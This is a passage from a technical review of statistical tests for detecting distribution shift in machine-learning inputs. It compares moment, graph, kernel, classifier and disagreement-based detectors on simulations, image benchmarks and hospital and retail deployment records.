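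*Maximum-of-Differences Test for Comparing Multivariate K-Sample Distributions* (Lan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares these tests with a new one. For each input, the new test computes the share of each sample that lies within a fixed distance and compares the two shares. It then takes the largest standardized difference over all inputs, after adjusting for the correlation between them. The simulations used 1,000 repetitions and a live sample twice as large as the training sample.

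The simulations in the table use 500 features and 150 inputs in total. The mean shift has a length of 1.3 standard deviations, spread evenly over all features. The covariance shift raises every variance by 3.6% and every correlation from 0 to about 0.035. In the third shift, the live inputs come from a multivariate t distribution with 45 degrees of freedom and the same mean and covariance as the Gaussian training inputs. The last column gives values calculated for Chen and Qin's test in the first row, Li and Chen's in the second, and either one in the third.

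| Shift | Original edge count | Generalized | Weighted | Maximum of differences | Moment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means | 16 | 39 | 48 | 19 | 54 |
| Covariances | 2 | 52 | 45 | 69 | over 99 |
| Gaussian to t | 40 | 99.7 | 61 | 100 | about 5 |

The paper gives two different sizes for each of the first two shifts. The calculations use the smaller ones, so they may understate the power of the moment tests. Even so, a direct test beats every graph-based test on both shifts, narrowly for the means and by a lot for the covariances.

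Graph-based tests have a real advantage in the third row. With 500 features, the squared length of a Gaussian input varies by about 6% around its average, but that of a t input varies by about 23%, because a shared random factor scales all its features. Some live inputs are therefore unusually close to the centre and others unusually far away, which changes the distances between inputs. This effect is easier to detect with more features, and with only 50 the maximum-of-differences test detected the shift just 20% of the time.

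Older comparisons include only classical moment tests. In *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (2013), Hotelling's test did very well on Gaussian mean shifts with few or moderately many features, but fell behind the graph-based tests as the number of features approached 100. When the covariances also changed, the likelihood-ratio test lost power quickly because it had to estimate so many parameters. *A General Asymptotic Framework for Distribution-Free Graph-Based Two-Sample Tests* (2015) found the same pattern for mean shifts. Hotelling's test led up to 70 features and was undefined at 100. These results are good evidence against the classical tests in high dimensions, but little evidence about Chen and Qin's or Li and Chen's tests, which don't use matrix inverses or determinants.

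### Kernel and classifier tests on the same data

Kernel tests have performed well in simulations with few features. *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026) compared many tests on a range of shifts, and MMD had the highest average power, 90% with two features and 82% with five. The original edge-count test averaged 56% and 40%. As the theory of kernel tests showed, high power with five features does not guarantee high power with 500.

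Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, compared kernel tests with a classifier test based on a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest tended to do very well when the distributions of individual features changed, even if only a few did. Kernel tests were better when only the dependence between features changed. This makes sense because each split in a tree uses only one feature.

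The forest also reduces the power lost by holding out data. Each tree uses a random resample that leaves out about a third of the inputs, so each input can be classified by the trees built without it, as if it were held out. Hediger and colleagues found that this raised power substantially compared with splitting the data. A permutation test supplies the cut-off. In an example with five features and 300 inputs per sample, the shift introduced a correlation of 0.8 between two features. The forest detected the change with a p-value of 0.0099, and its feature importance scores correctly identified the two features.

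Simulations that run high-dimensional moment tests, kernel tests and classifiers side by side are rare. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) uses 500 features and 250 inputs per sample, and two of its four models shift the means and variances. The competitors it lists are general-purpose methods, such as the energy distance and MMD with and without a learned kernel. They include no direct test of means or variances, so the comparison doesn't show whether a neural network performs well enough on those two models to justify its added complexity.

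### The choice of shifts

Authors choose the shifts in their simulations and usually choose ones that suit their own test. In *A New Two-Sample Test for Covariance Matrices in High Dimensions*, the test that combines leading eigenvalues with a sum-type statistic was the most powerful of four in every case shown. But the test is designed to detect eigenvalues that stand out from the noise, and even the paper's robustness checks use matrices that have them.

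Shu and Zhu's power results are a clearer example. With 200 features and samples of 120 and 150, their test detected a rise in every correlation from 0 to 0.002 in 39% of repetitions, and a rise to 0.005 in 92%. The test can detect such small correlations because of its transformation, which in this case adds a multiple of the average of all features to each feature. If every correlation rises to 0.002, the variance of that average rises by 40%. Simply comparing this one variance between the samples would detect the change about half the time. If half of the new correlations were negative, that variance would hardly change and the transformation would offer no such advantage.

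In another of their simulations, 80 of 200 features acquired a common correlation, while the other 120 had a variance of 25 and did not change. Li and Chen's test had almost no power over much of the range of correlations, because noise from the high-variance features hid the change. Shu and Zhu's test detected the change 59% of the time at a correlation of 0.05, but unlike Li and Chen's, it standardizes the covariance entries. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation first would give Li and Chen's test a power of roughly 75%, so its low power here is mostly due to the features' different scales.

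Simulations can show how a test behaves under a given shift, but not how often that shift occurs in practice. Most also use simple correlation patterns and independent inputs, whereas live inputs often arrive in related groups. A partial remedy is to take the correlations from real data. Shu and Zhu did this to measure false alarm rates. They drew two Gaussian samples with the same sample sizes as their breast tumour data, both using the covariance matrix estimated from that data. At the nominal 5% level, Li and Chen's test raised a false alarm in 11.2% of 500 repetitions, the maximum-type test in 13.4% and Shu and Zhu's own test in 6.6%.

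## Experiments with imposed shifts on real data

Real images and medical records have more complicated correlations than most simulated features. To use real data and still know that a shift took place, researchers change part of an existing dataset, or train a model on one collection and apply it to another. They then count how often each test detects a shift.

### Failing Loudly

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton established the usual design for these experiments in *Failing Loudly* (2018). They used MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, and CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles have 3,072 values each. They imposed ten shifts, mostly on 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and tested at the 5% level with 10 to 10,000 live images.

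Most of their detectors turn each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then apply a two-sample test. The representations include the raw pixels, 32 principal components, 32 features from an autoencoder (a network that compresses images) and the ten class probabilities from a label classifier (a network trained to recognize the digit or object). The tests are per-feature Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with a Bonferroni correction, and MMD with a permutation cut-off. They also ran a classifier two-sample test, whose classifier they call a domain classifier.

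The table gives the percentage of shifts detected, averaged over all ten types. MMD has no value at 10,000 images because computing it would have taken too long.

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label classifier's outputs, per-feature tests | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Untrained autoencoder, per-feature tests | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Principal components, per-feature tests | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
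| Raw pixels, per-feature tests | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The best method overall was the first, black-box shift detection, which was designed for label shift. Under label shift, a change in the mix of classes always changes the mix of predictions, provided the classifier's table of error rates is invertible. For example, suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time in each of two classes. If the second class grows from 10% to 30% of the inputs, the share that the classifier assigns to it rises from 18% to 34%. This guarantee doesn't hold for covariate shift, because different inputs can produce the same outputs, but the method still worked well on most of the imposed shifts.

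With 100 live images, the domain classifier had only 50 to learn from, while the label classifier had learned from 40,000 to 50,000 labelled images. The gap between 47% and 21% therefore reflects the value of features learned from other data more than the quality of classifiers as tests. With 10,000 live images, the figures are closer, at 79% and 67%.

The next table breaks down the results for the label classifier's outputs. Each figure comes from only 30 tests, so its standard error can be as high as 9 percentage points.

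| Shift | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Medium noise | 13 | 23 | 37 |
| Strong noise | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| Small rotation, translation and zoom | 30 | 70 | 93 |
| Medium rotation, translation and zoom | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| Large rotation, translation and zoom | 70 | 97 | 100 |
| Changes calculated to fool a classifier | 43 | 83 | 90 |
| Some or all images of one class removed | 7 | 40 | 70 |
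| Medium rotation etc., and one class removed | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Medium rotation etc., and only one class left | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The detection rate also depends on the share of images that changed. With 100 live images, the same method detected 25% of the shifts when one image in ten had changed and 64% when all had. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced the original detection rates for three methods to within 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

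### What the results imply for means and covariances

Rabanser and colleagues did not run a test that directly compares means or covariances, but some of their results indicate where such a test would have done better or worse.

If a label classifier is confident and correct, its output for a given class is close to 1 for a tenth of the training images and close to 0 for the rest. Removing that class entirely from the live images lowers the average output from 0.1 to 0, and the largest gap between the training and live cumulative curves is also 0.1. With ten outputs and a Bonferroni correction, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs roughly 300 to 600 live images to detect this gap half the time, depending on the size of the training sample. A comparison of average outputs needs about 75. The calculation fits the benchmark's detection rates of 7% at 200 images and 33% at 500, given that a third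 of the trials removed the whole class.

Noise is a natural case for comparing covariances, because it adds the same variance in every direction. On CIFAR-10, the 32 principal components hold about 80% of the total variance, so the average component has about 380 times as much variance as the average discarded direction. The relative increase in variance from noise is therefore about 380 times as large in the average discarded direction. The PCA reconstruction error measures variance in the discarded directions, so it should be much more sensitive to noise than tests on the components alone.

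But a comparison of average outputs would have done worse than the per-feature tests in some cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the order of the values, so if an output rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 for most images, the test can easily detect the change even though the average output hardly moves. Taking logarithms of the outputs before comparing their means would reduce this problem.

The results for MMD on raw pixels are at best a rough guide to how a test of means would perform, because a few directions account for most of the variance in these images.

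### Features from inside the network

The outputs of a label classifier omit much of what the network computes. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an earlier stage of the computation. For each input, it records how much every incoming feature contributes to every neuron in one layer, and it averages these contributions over the training images of each class. It then measures a new input's distance from each class's average, and a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class compares these distances between the two samples.

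This construction is closely related to comparing moments. Let zₖ be the layer's incoming features for one input, mᵢₖ their averages in class i, and aₖ the sum of the squared weights that connect feature k to the neurons. The distance from class i works out as

√(Σₖ aₖ(zₖ − mᵢₖ)²)

If the live features have means μₖ and variances vₖ, the average squared distance is Σₖ aₖ(vₖ + (μₖ − mᵢₖ)²). This average depends on the features only through their means and variances, although the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests can also respond to changes in shape.

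Arnal and colleagues applied noise, blur and geometric changes at six intensities to 25%, 50% or 100% of the live images from five datasets. Averaged over these settings, MAGDiff detected 41% of shifts with 100 images and 80% with 1,000. Black-box shift detection, the only method they compared it with, detected 25% and 59%. The difference was largest for blur. With 100 MNIST images, half of them blurred at the fourth intensity, MAGDiff detected the shift 63% of the time and black-box shift detection 0.4%.

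The false-positive rate of 0.4% is well below the permitted 5%, so the tests on the outputs were very conservative. A permutation cut-off would probably have reduced MAGDiff's advantage, which also depended on the dataset and the layer. On FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, MAGDiff detected 45% of shifts using the last layer and 54% using the third from last, compared with 46% for the outputs. Arnal and colleagues found no improvement for label shift, which makes sense because the outputs already summarize what the network has learned about the classes.

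### Detectron and very small samples

A hospital may want to know after a few dozen patients whether a model is safe to use there. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) developed a test for this, called Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It relies on the idea that training data determine a model's predictions on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones. If new classifiers can fit the training data as well as the deployed model does and still disagree with it on the live inputs, the training data give little support for the model's predictions on those inputs.

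1. Starting from the deployed model, train a classifier to predict the training labels correctly and to disagree with the model on the live inputs. With m live inputs, each disagreement has weight 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all of them is worth less than one correct training prediction.
2. Set aside the live inputs on which the new classifier disagrees, and train another on the rest. Repeat until there are up to five classifiers.
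3. Record the share of live inputs on which at least one classifier disagrees with the model.
4. Do the same for 100 samples of m unseen inputs from the training population. Raise an alarm if the live share exceeds 95% of the values obtained from these samples.

A second version compares how uncertain the group of classifiers is on each input, measured by the entropy of their average prediction. It usually has more power than the first. Either version can require hundreds of rounds of training, but most of these can happen before deployment.

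Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three natural shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer collection built to resemble CIFAR-10, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and the heart disease data contain patient records from different health systems. The table gives detection rates in percent at the 5% significance level. Each rate is based on 100 live samples of either 10 or 50 inputs.

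| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 | Heart disease, 10 | Heart disease, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy version | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 | 13 | 64 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5 | 4 | 16 | 89 | 11 | 66 |
| Label classifier's outputs | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 | 13 | 46 |
| Domain classifier | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 | 15 | 98 |
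| MMD with a learned kernel | 24 | 5 | 42 | 69 | 9 | 27 |

Detectron did best in every column, by a wide margin on Camelyon17 with ten images. On CIFAR-10.1 with ten images, it barely beat an ordinary ensemble (several networks trained separately on the same task). The learned kernel's detection rate on CIFAR-10.1 fell from 24% to 5% with more data, a drop too large to be chance. The kernel's training or cut-off may have been unsuitable for such small samples.

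The relative Mahalanobis distance compares an input's distance from the nearest class mean with its distance from the overall mean. It did about as well as the label classifier's outputs on Camelyon17 and better on the heart disease data with 50 patients, but could not detect the subtle shift to CIFAR-10.1. This method scores individual inputs, so its results are weak evidence about a test that compares the two samples' means and covariances.

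The model's accuracy fell in all three cases, so these experiments show that Detectron can detect harmful shifts, but they don't test whether it ignores harmless ones.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly tried new tests on the same kinds of comparison. Bansal and colleagues imposed blur, swirls and noise on CIFAR-10 images, and their rank-based classifier tests had more power than the usual accuracy test at every severity, even with a weak classifier. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) reports that both versions of its test had power close to 1 when comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, higher than the other tests evaluated, which used learned kernels or classifiers.

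*Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) uses the same pair of datasets, with 100 to 300 images per sample. Its test treats kernel-transformed data as Gaussian, which amounts to comparing the means and covariances of the kernel features. The paper compares this test only with versions of MMD, so its results don't show whether the kernel improves on comparing the means and covariances of the original data.

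Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, compared shift detectors from three open-source libraries. They trained networks on one collection of aerial photographs, applied them to two others, and passed the networks' internal features to the detectors. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, fell from 98% to 84% on the harder collection.

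Eight of the detectors compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 live images with the training data. Detection generally improved with larger windows, though the Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, did well even with 16 images. However, detection rates were measured only on shifted windows, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The rates alone therefore can't identify the best method.

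The other detectors scored one image at a time. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of six, with an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.713 to 0.732 for the others. It was also the slowest, at 3.7 milliseconds per image. Almansour and Tonguz call these methods' detection performance modest, which is fair for single images, but the same scores could provide strong evidence about a group of images. If the scores are roughly Gaussian with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.773 means that the average live score is 1.06 standard deviations higher. For a window of 16 images, this is 4.2 standard errors, so a test of the average score would detect the shift more than 99% of the time.

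### Predicting accuracy from the Fréchet distance

Monitoring teams usually care more about how much accuracy a model has lost than about whether its inputs have changed. In *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, Deng and Zheng (2020) tried to predict accuracy from the squared Fréchet distance F² between the training and live features.

Deng and Zheng first created shifted datasets from labelled images by replacing the backgrounds and applying three randomly chosen changes, such as rotation or a different brightness. This gave 3,000 altered versions of a digit dataset and 1,600 of a photograph dataset. The altered images kept their labels, so Deng and Zheng could calculate the model's accuracy on each version. The rank correlation between F² and accuracy was about −0.91 for both datasets.

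They then fitted two models to predict accuracy, a straight line in F² and a neural network that also took the live mean vector and a summary of the covariance matrix as inputs. The table compares the predictions with the true accuracy, in percent, on five real datasets.

| Live dataset | True accuracy | Straight line | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5 | 26.3 | 27.5 |
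| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1 | 50.1 | 64.1 |
| Pascal | 86.1 | 83.9 | 87.8 |
| Caltech | 93.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet | 88.8 | 83.2 | 91.8 |

The line's largest errors were about 14 percentage points, on USPS and Caltech. Caltech photographs have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, unlike the cluttered scenes in the training data. This difference makes F² large, but it also makes the objects easier to recognize. The neural network's error on Caltech was only 4 points, which suggests that the mean and covariance contain information about accuracy that is lost when F² reduces them to a single number.

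A simpler method counts the predictions with confidence above some threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, its typical error on the three photograph datasets was 1.5 points, half that of the neural network. On digits, though, the error was 18 points, and a team without live labels can't tell which threshold will work.

### Later predictors and their failures

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested the Fréchet distance on CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as noise, fog and blur. Two corrupted datasets had almost the same distance from the training data, 223.4 and 224.0, but the model was 61% accurate on one and 47% on the other. MMD had the same problem, with accuracies of 67% and 48% at distances of 87.6 and 88.4.

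Most later methods use the model's predictions. *K-means Clustering Based Feature Consistency Alignment for Label-free Model Evaluation* (2023) describes two of them. One relates the loss of accuracy to the drop in the model's average confidence. The other, average thresholded confidence, learns a confidence threshold from labelled data and predicts accuracy as the share of live inputs above it. ProjNorm instead fine-tunes a network on the live inputs and measures how far its parameters are from those of a network fine-tuned on training data.

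Xie and colleagues propose a dispersion score. They group the live inputs by predicted class and measure how far the groups' average features lie from the overall average. If group j has mⱼ inputs and average μⱼ, the overall average is μ̄ and there are k classes, the score is

log[Σⱼ mⱼ‖μⱼ − μ̄‖²/(k − 1)]

The sum is the part of the live features' total variation that lies between predicted classes. Xie and colleagues found that the rest, the variation within those classes, had little relation to accuracy. F² combines both parts with the shift in the overall mean, which helps explain why it can mislead. The sum grows with the number of inputs, so scores are comparable only for samples of the same size.

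The next table shows how much of the variation in error across corrupted datasets each measure explains (R², averaged over three networks).

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| ProjNorm | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Dispersion score | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The Fréchet distance usually put the datasets in the right order of error, even when it estimated their accuracy poorly. Its rank correlation with error averaged between 0.97 and 0.98, which is better than the pairs of corrupted datasets might suggest. But all of these corruptions make images harder to recognize. The order would be less reliable in a set that also included shifts that make the task easier, like Caltech.

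The dispersion score can also miss a large drop in accuracy, because the predicted classes can remain well separated when a change makes the model confidently mistake one class for another.

### Clear shifts that did no harm

Rabanser and colleagues tested a large shift using COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects, each taken from all sides. They trained a classifier on views between 0 and 175 degrees and used views between 180 and 355 degrees as live data. The tests clearly detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. When the researchers shuffled the angles between the two samples, the tests correctly detected no shift.

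They also found an unexpected but harmless shift in MNIST itself. Its standard training and test sets are supposed to be random samples from one population, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. The p-value for the difference was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

### Why a distance on inputs cannot settle harm

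Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x. Under covariate shift, e(x) stays the same and only the frequency of each input changes. If r(x) is the density ratio, then

live error − training error = average of (r(x) − 1)e(x) over the training population

Because r averages 1, this is the covariance between r and e. The error rises if the inputs that have become more common are ones the model gets wrong, and falls if they are ones it gets right. A distance between the input distributions measures how much r varies, but contains no information about e.

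For example, suppose the bank approves applicants whose credit score is above 0. Scores have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 1. The model is wrong for 30% of applicants within half a standard deviation of the cut-off and for 2% of the others, which gives an overall error of 8.8%. Now move the mean of the inputs by one standard deviation in different directions:

| Shift | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Live error |
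|---|---|---|
| Scores rise | 1 | 3.7% |
| Scores fall | 1 | 12.7% |
| A feature unrelated to the score or the errors rises | 1 | 8.8% |

The covariances stay the same, so F² is also 1 in each row if all features have a standard deviation of 1.

How much a shift harms performance also depends on the model. On the same aerial photographs, ResNet-18 lost 14 percentage points and ViT-B/16, a larger network, lost only 7, so no distance computed from the pixels could have predicted both losses.

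Under covariate shift, the change in error is at most the total variation distance between the input distributions, so a small distance rules out a large change in error. Matching means and covariances give no such guarantee, because they can be identical even when the total variation distance is at its maximum of 1, as in the coin-flip example.

### Adding information about the model or the outcomes

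Despite these limits, Kanneganti and colleagues use F² as a signal of lost performance. Other methods are meant to supply the missing information about e. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025) measures the drift in each feature separately and weights it by the feature's importance to the model. This reduces alarms about features the model hardly uses, but it doesn't show whether a change in an important feature moves inputs towards or away from the model's errors.

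In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) build on Detectron's use of disagreement. They criticize earlier methods for lacking guarantees against alarms on harmless shifts and for needing the training data during monitoring. Their method, D3M, learns a probability distribution over the weights of the network's last layer instead of a single set of weights. It draws many versions of the predictions from this distribution and records the largest share of inputs on which any one version disagrees with the deployed model. It raises an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with held-out data from the training population. The researchers report few false alarms on harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with standard methods on harmful ones.

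In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) address the same problem with a model that generates network weights, and report better detection than the closest comparable method.

Disagreement is only a substitute for error. If all the classifiers have learned the same misleading pattern, such as that cows stand on grass, they will agree on a photo of a cow on a beach and all be wrong. D3M's guarantees therefore depend on assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

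Rabanser and colleagues instead measure the model's accuracy on a small number of labeled live inputs, the ones that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as live. These inputs are the most typical of the shift, so the model's accuracy on them can exaggerate the harm. If only 10% of live inputs have changed and the model fails on all of them, its accuracy on the selected inputs may be close to zero, even though its overall accuracy has fallen by at most 10 percentage points.

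Labelling a random sample of live inputs avoids this bias and requires no assumption about the type of shift. If the model was 90% accurate on the training population, about 70 random labels are enough to detect a fall to 80% accuracy four times out of five, with a 5% false alarm rate.

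## Records from deployed systems

Few organisations have published results from monitors running on live systems. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, note that few reports describe practical experience of monitoring medical imaging algorithms. Their employer, the Mayo Clinic, has released 17 such algorithms into its radiology practice since 2019. Most of the available studies replay stored records or add artificial drift to them. These records still contain problems that simulations usually leave out, such as identifier columns, related inputs and ordinary week-to-week variation.

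### A table behind a live recommender

In October 2026, researchers at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol tested five methods on a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the company's live recommendation system. Their paper, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reports that 148 of the table's 158 numeric columns contained only zeros. The other ten were three identifiers, the size of each product collection and six similarity measures.

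The table has no real outcome, so the researchers created one that equals 1 if a collection has any visual similarity to the item it was built around. To create drift, they based the outcome on textual similarity instead for some rows. The inputs stayed the same, so this is concept drift, not covariate shift. All five tests could respond to it because they compared the ten inputs together with the artificial outcome.

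The researchers split the data into 50 blocks of about 2.75 million rows, introduced drift from the 30th block on, and compared each block with a fixed reference sample. Strong drift changed up to 26% of the outcomes in a block, and weak drift up to 1.4%. The table gives the percentage of blocks that raised an alarm, averaged over sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift.

| Test | Strong drift | Weak drift | No drift |
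|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random features | 80.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7 | 14 | 10 |
| Exact MMD | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, each column | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, random projections | 100 | 100 | 100 |

MMD is a kernel distance between two samples. Its random-feature version replaces the kernel with 200 random cosine functions of the inputs and measures the squared distance between the two samples' means of those functions. This version took 2.7 seconds per block, while exact MMD took 36 seconds on only 3,000 rows from each sample. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the earth mover's distance between the samples along random directions.

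Simply comparing the share of positive outcomes would also have detected the strong drift. In a fully affected block, the share rises from 22% to 32%, which is obvious in a sample of this size. Under weak drift it rises from 22.0% to 22.5%, about four standard errors if the rows are independent. MMD² is much less sensitive to the weak drift because it is a squared distance. Changing one-eighteenth as many outcomes makes MMD² about 324 times smaller.

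The 3.2% false alarm rate comes from a single block before the drift began, which raised an alarm in every run. Collections in this block were 19% larger on average, the standard deviation of their size was 17% higher, and their similarity scores were 11–13% lower. The artificial outcome still followed its original rule, so this was a real covariate shift, and a comparison of means would easily have detected it. The paper attributes the shift to daily traffic patterns in one passage and to an unusual group of collections in another. The second explanation fits better, because the researchers had ordered the rows by a scrambled identifier rather than by time.

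### How identifier columns distort a comparison

The per-column Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on every block because of two identifier columns, one with about 5.9 million distinct values and the other with 183,000. The gap between the cumulative curves was about 0.20 for these columns, whether or not there was drift, and about 0.06 for the outcome when it drifted. At these sample sizes, a gap of about 0.02 is enough to raise an alarm.

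This test used only the first 10,000 reference rows and the first 20,000 rows of each block, which are not random samples. The random-feature test used whole blocks and a larger reference sample, and its statistic stayed low on most blocks without drift. This suggests that the row limits caused the problem, though the researchers did not check this by sampling at random or removing the identifiers. They suspect that exact MMD failed because its bandwidth varied between blocks. A simpler explanation is that exact MMD used the same limited samples, which did differ from each other.

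An identifier would also distort a distance based on means or covariances. If its values ran from 1 to 5.9 million, a shift of half a standard deviation would add about 7 × 10¹¹ to the ordinary squared distance between means. The Trendyol researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by dividing each column by its reference standard deviation. For a roughly Gaussian column, a gap of 0.20 corresponds to a mean shift of about half a standard deviation, which adds 0.26 to the squared Fréchet distance after scaling. The outcome's gap of 0.06 adds only about 0.02.

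The effect on covariances can be worse. Suppose the reference rows cover only a tenth of the identifier's range. After scaling, the identifier's variance in the live data is about 100 instead of 1, which adds about 9,800 to the squared Frobenius distance. A monitoring team should therefore leave identifiers out or replace them with something meaningful, such as the age of an account.

### A Fréchet drift score for machine-learning services

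Kanneganti and colleagues designed their Fréchet Data Drift Score for customers who buy predictions from a provider and cannot inspect its model. The score is the squared Fréchet distance between a baseline window and the current one. Their detector trains a small decision tree to imitate the service, uses the tree to estimate each feature's importance, and weights the score by those estimates. The detector reports "real" drift, meaning drift that affects the service's performance, if the weighted score exceeds its mean by a chosen number of standard deviations. It classifies other changes as "pseudo" drift.

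The August 2026 evaluation did not use live streams. The researchers took five public archived datasets, ranging from 45,325 electricity price records to 3.9 million readings from body sensors, and generated the drift artificially. They compared their detector with MMD and four others:

- ADWIN, which monitors a model's errors over a window of changing length
- D3, which trains a classifier to separate old inputs from new ones
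- SCSD, a classifier two-sample test that runs repeatedly
- STUDD, which monitors how well a second model imitates the first

The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the Fréchet-based detector | Real drift it found | Accuracy of MMD | Best accuracy of the five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body sensors | 91 | 71 | 52 | 69 |
| Electricity | 90 | 72 | 69 | 77 |
| Weather | 89 | 71 | 54 | 69 |
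| Poker hands | 88 | 75 | 54 | 70 |
| Airline delays | 90 | 69 | 65 | 68 |

The comparison is less demanding than it looks. On the body-sensor data, STUDD reached 69% accuracy while finding only 4% of the real drift, so a detector that never reported real drift would have scored about as well. The decision tree was also trained on all four kinds of drift used in the evaluation, an advantage a team facing a new kind of drift would not have.

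The results provide little evidence about the Fréchet distance itself, because the evaluation did not include an unweighted version of the score. The paper also describes the weighting in two ways. One formula weights a separate Fréchet distance for each feature, which ignores correlations between features. The algorithm instead multiplies a single total by each feature's importance and adds the products, which only rescales the total by a constant.

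Another version shortens its window of past data after repeated alarms and lengthens it after quiet periods. This reduced missed drifts from 640 to 160 on the poker data and from 80 to 32 on the airline data.

### Natural shifts in hospitals

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) looked for naturally occurring shifts in 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 78,542 patients of a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020. They compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, leaving 30 days in between, and applied MMD to a combination of autoencoder features and the outputs of a disease classifier. The test detected the start and end of the first COVID-19 wave, with a delay, although the classifier's average AUROC hardly changed.

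Kore and colleagues also added patients from chosen groups to samples of 4,000 images. The test detected the change when 5% of the sample was extra patients aged 18–35, but needed 30% for patients over 65. They could not explain the difference. For a comparison of means, part of the explanation is the share of the population each group already has. If a group has share s, replacing a fraction ε of the sample with its members moves the mean by ε(1 − s) times the gap between the group's mean and everyone else's. Patients over 65 made up 62% of the population, so adding more of them changed little. A larger gap may be why the test detected extra inpatients, the largest patient class, more easily than extra outpatients.

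Sample size also had a large effect. With 4,000 images, the test detected an added 40% of male patients, but with 500 the p-value never fell below 0.1. A small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to study a model that predicts death within two weeks. They applied MMD to the model's outputs.

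| Change | Detected? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, more clearly at younger ages |
| Sex | No |
| Admission from a nursing home or acute care | Yes |
| Model from community hospitals used in academic ones | Yes |
| Model from academic hospitals used in community ones | No |
| Fewer BNP or D-dimer blood tests | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin blood test | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
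| April 2020, during the first wave | Yes |

The pandemic results show how a long window can dilute a short shift. MMD is symmetric, but the result for hospital type depends on the direction of the comparison. Each comparison uses the outputs of a model trained on the source hospitals, so swapping the source and target changes the representation.

Several of these changes harmed the model's performance, unlike the shift in the X-ray study. For patients with respiratory disease, AUROC fell by 0.12 after the changes in blood testing. Subasri and colleagues also found that retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals.

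Whether an alarm indicates harm also depends on what the team monitors. In an experiment, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, 2026) altered the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions to which the final layer is insensitive, so the predictions did not change. MMD detected all six alterations when applied to 64 principal components of the features, but none when applied to the outputs.

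They then applied 30 image changes, such as blur and noise, to the inputs of both classifiers. The shift in the mean output probabilities best predicted the rise in Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, and neither measure based on principal components beat a simple baseline at this. But MMD on the principal components best predicted the loss of AUROC, so the best signal depends on how the team defines harm.

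### The case for statistically valid monitoring

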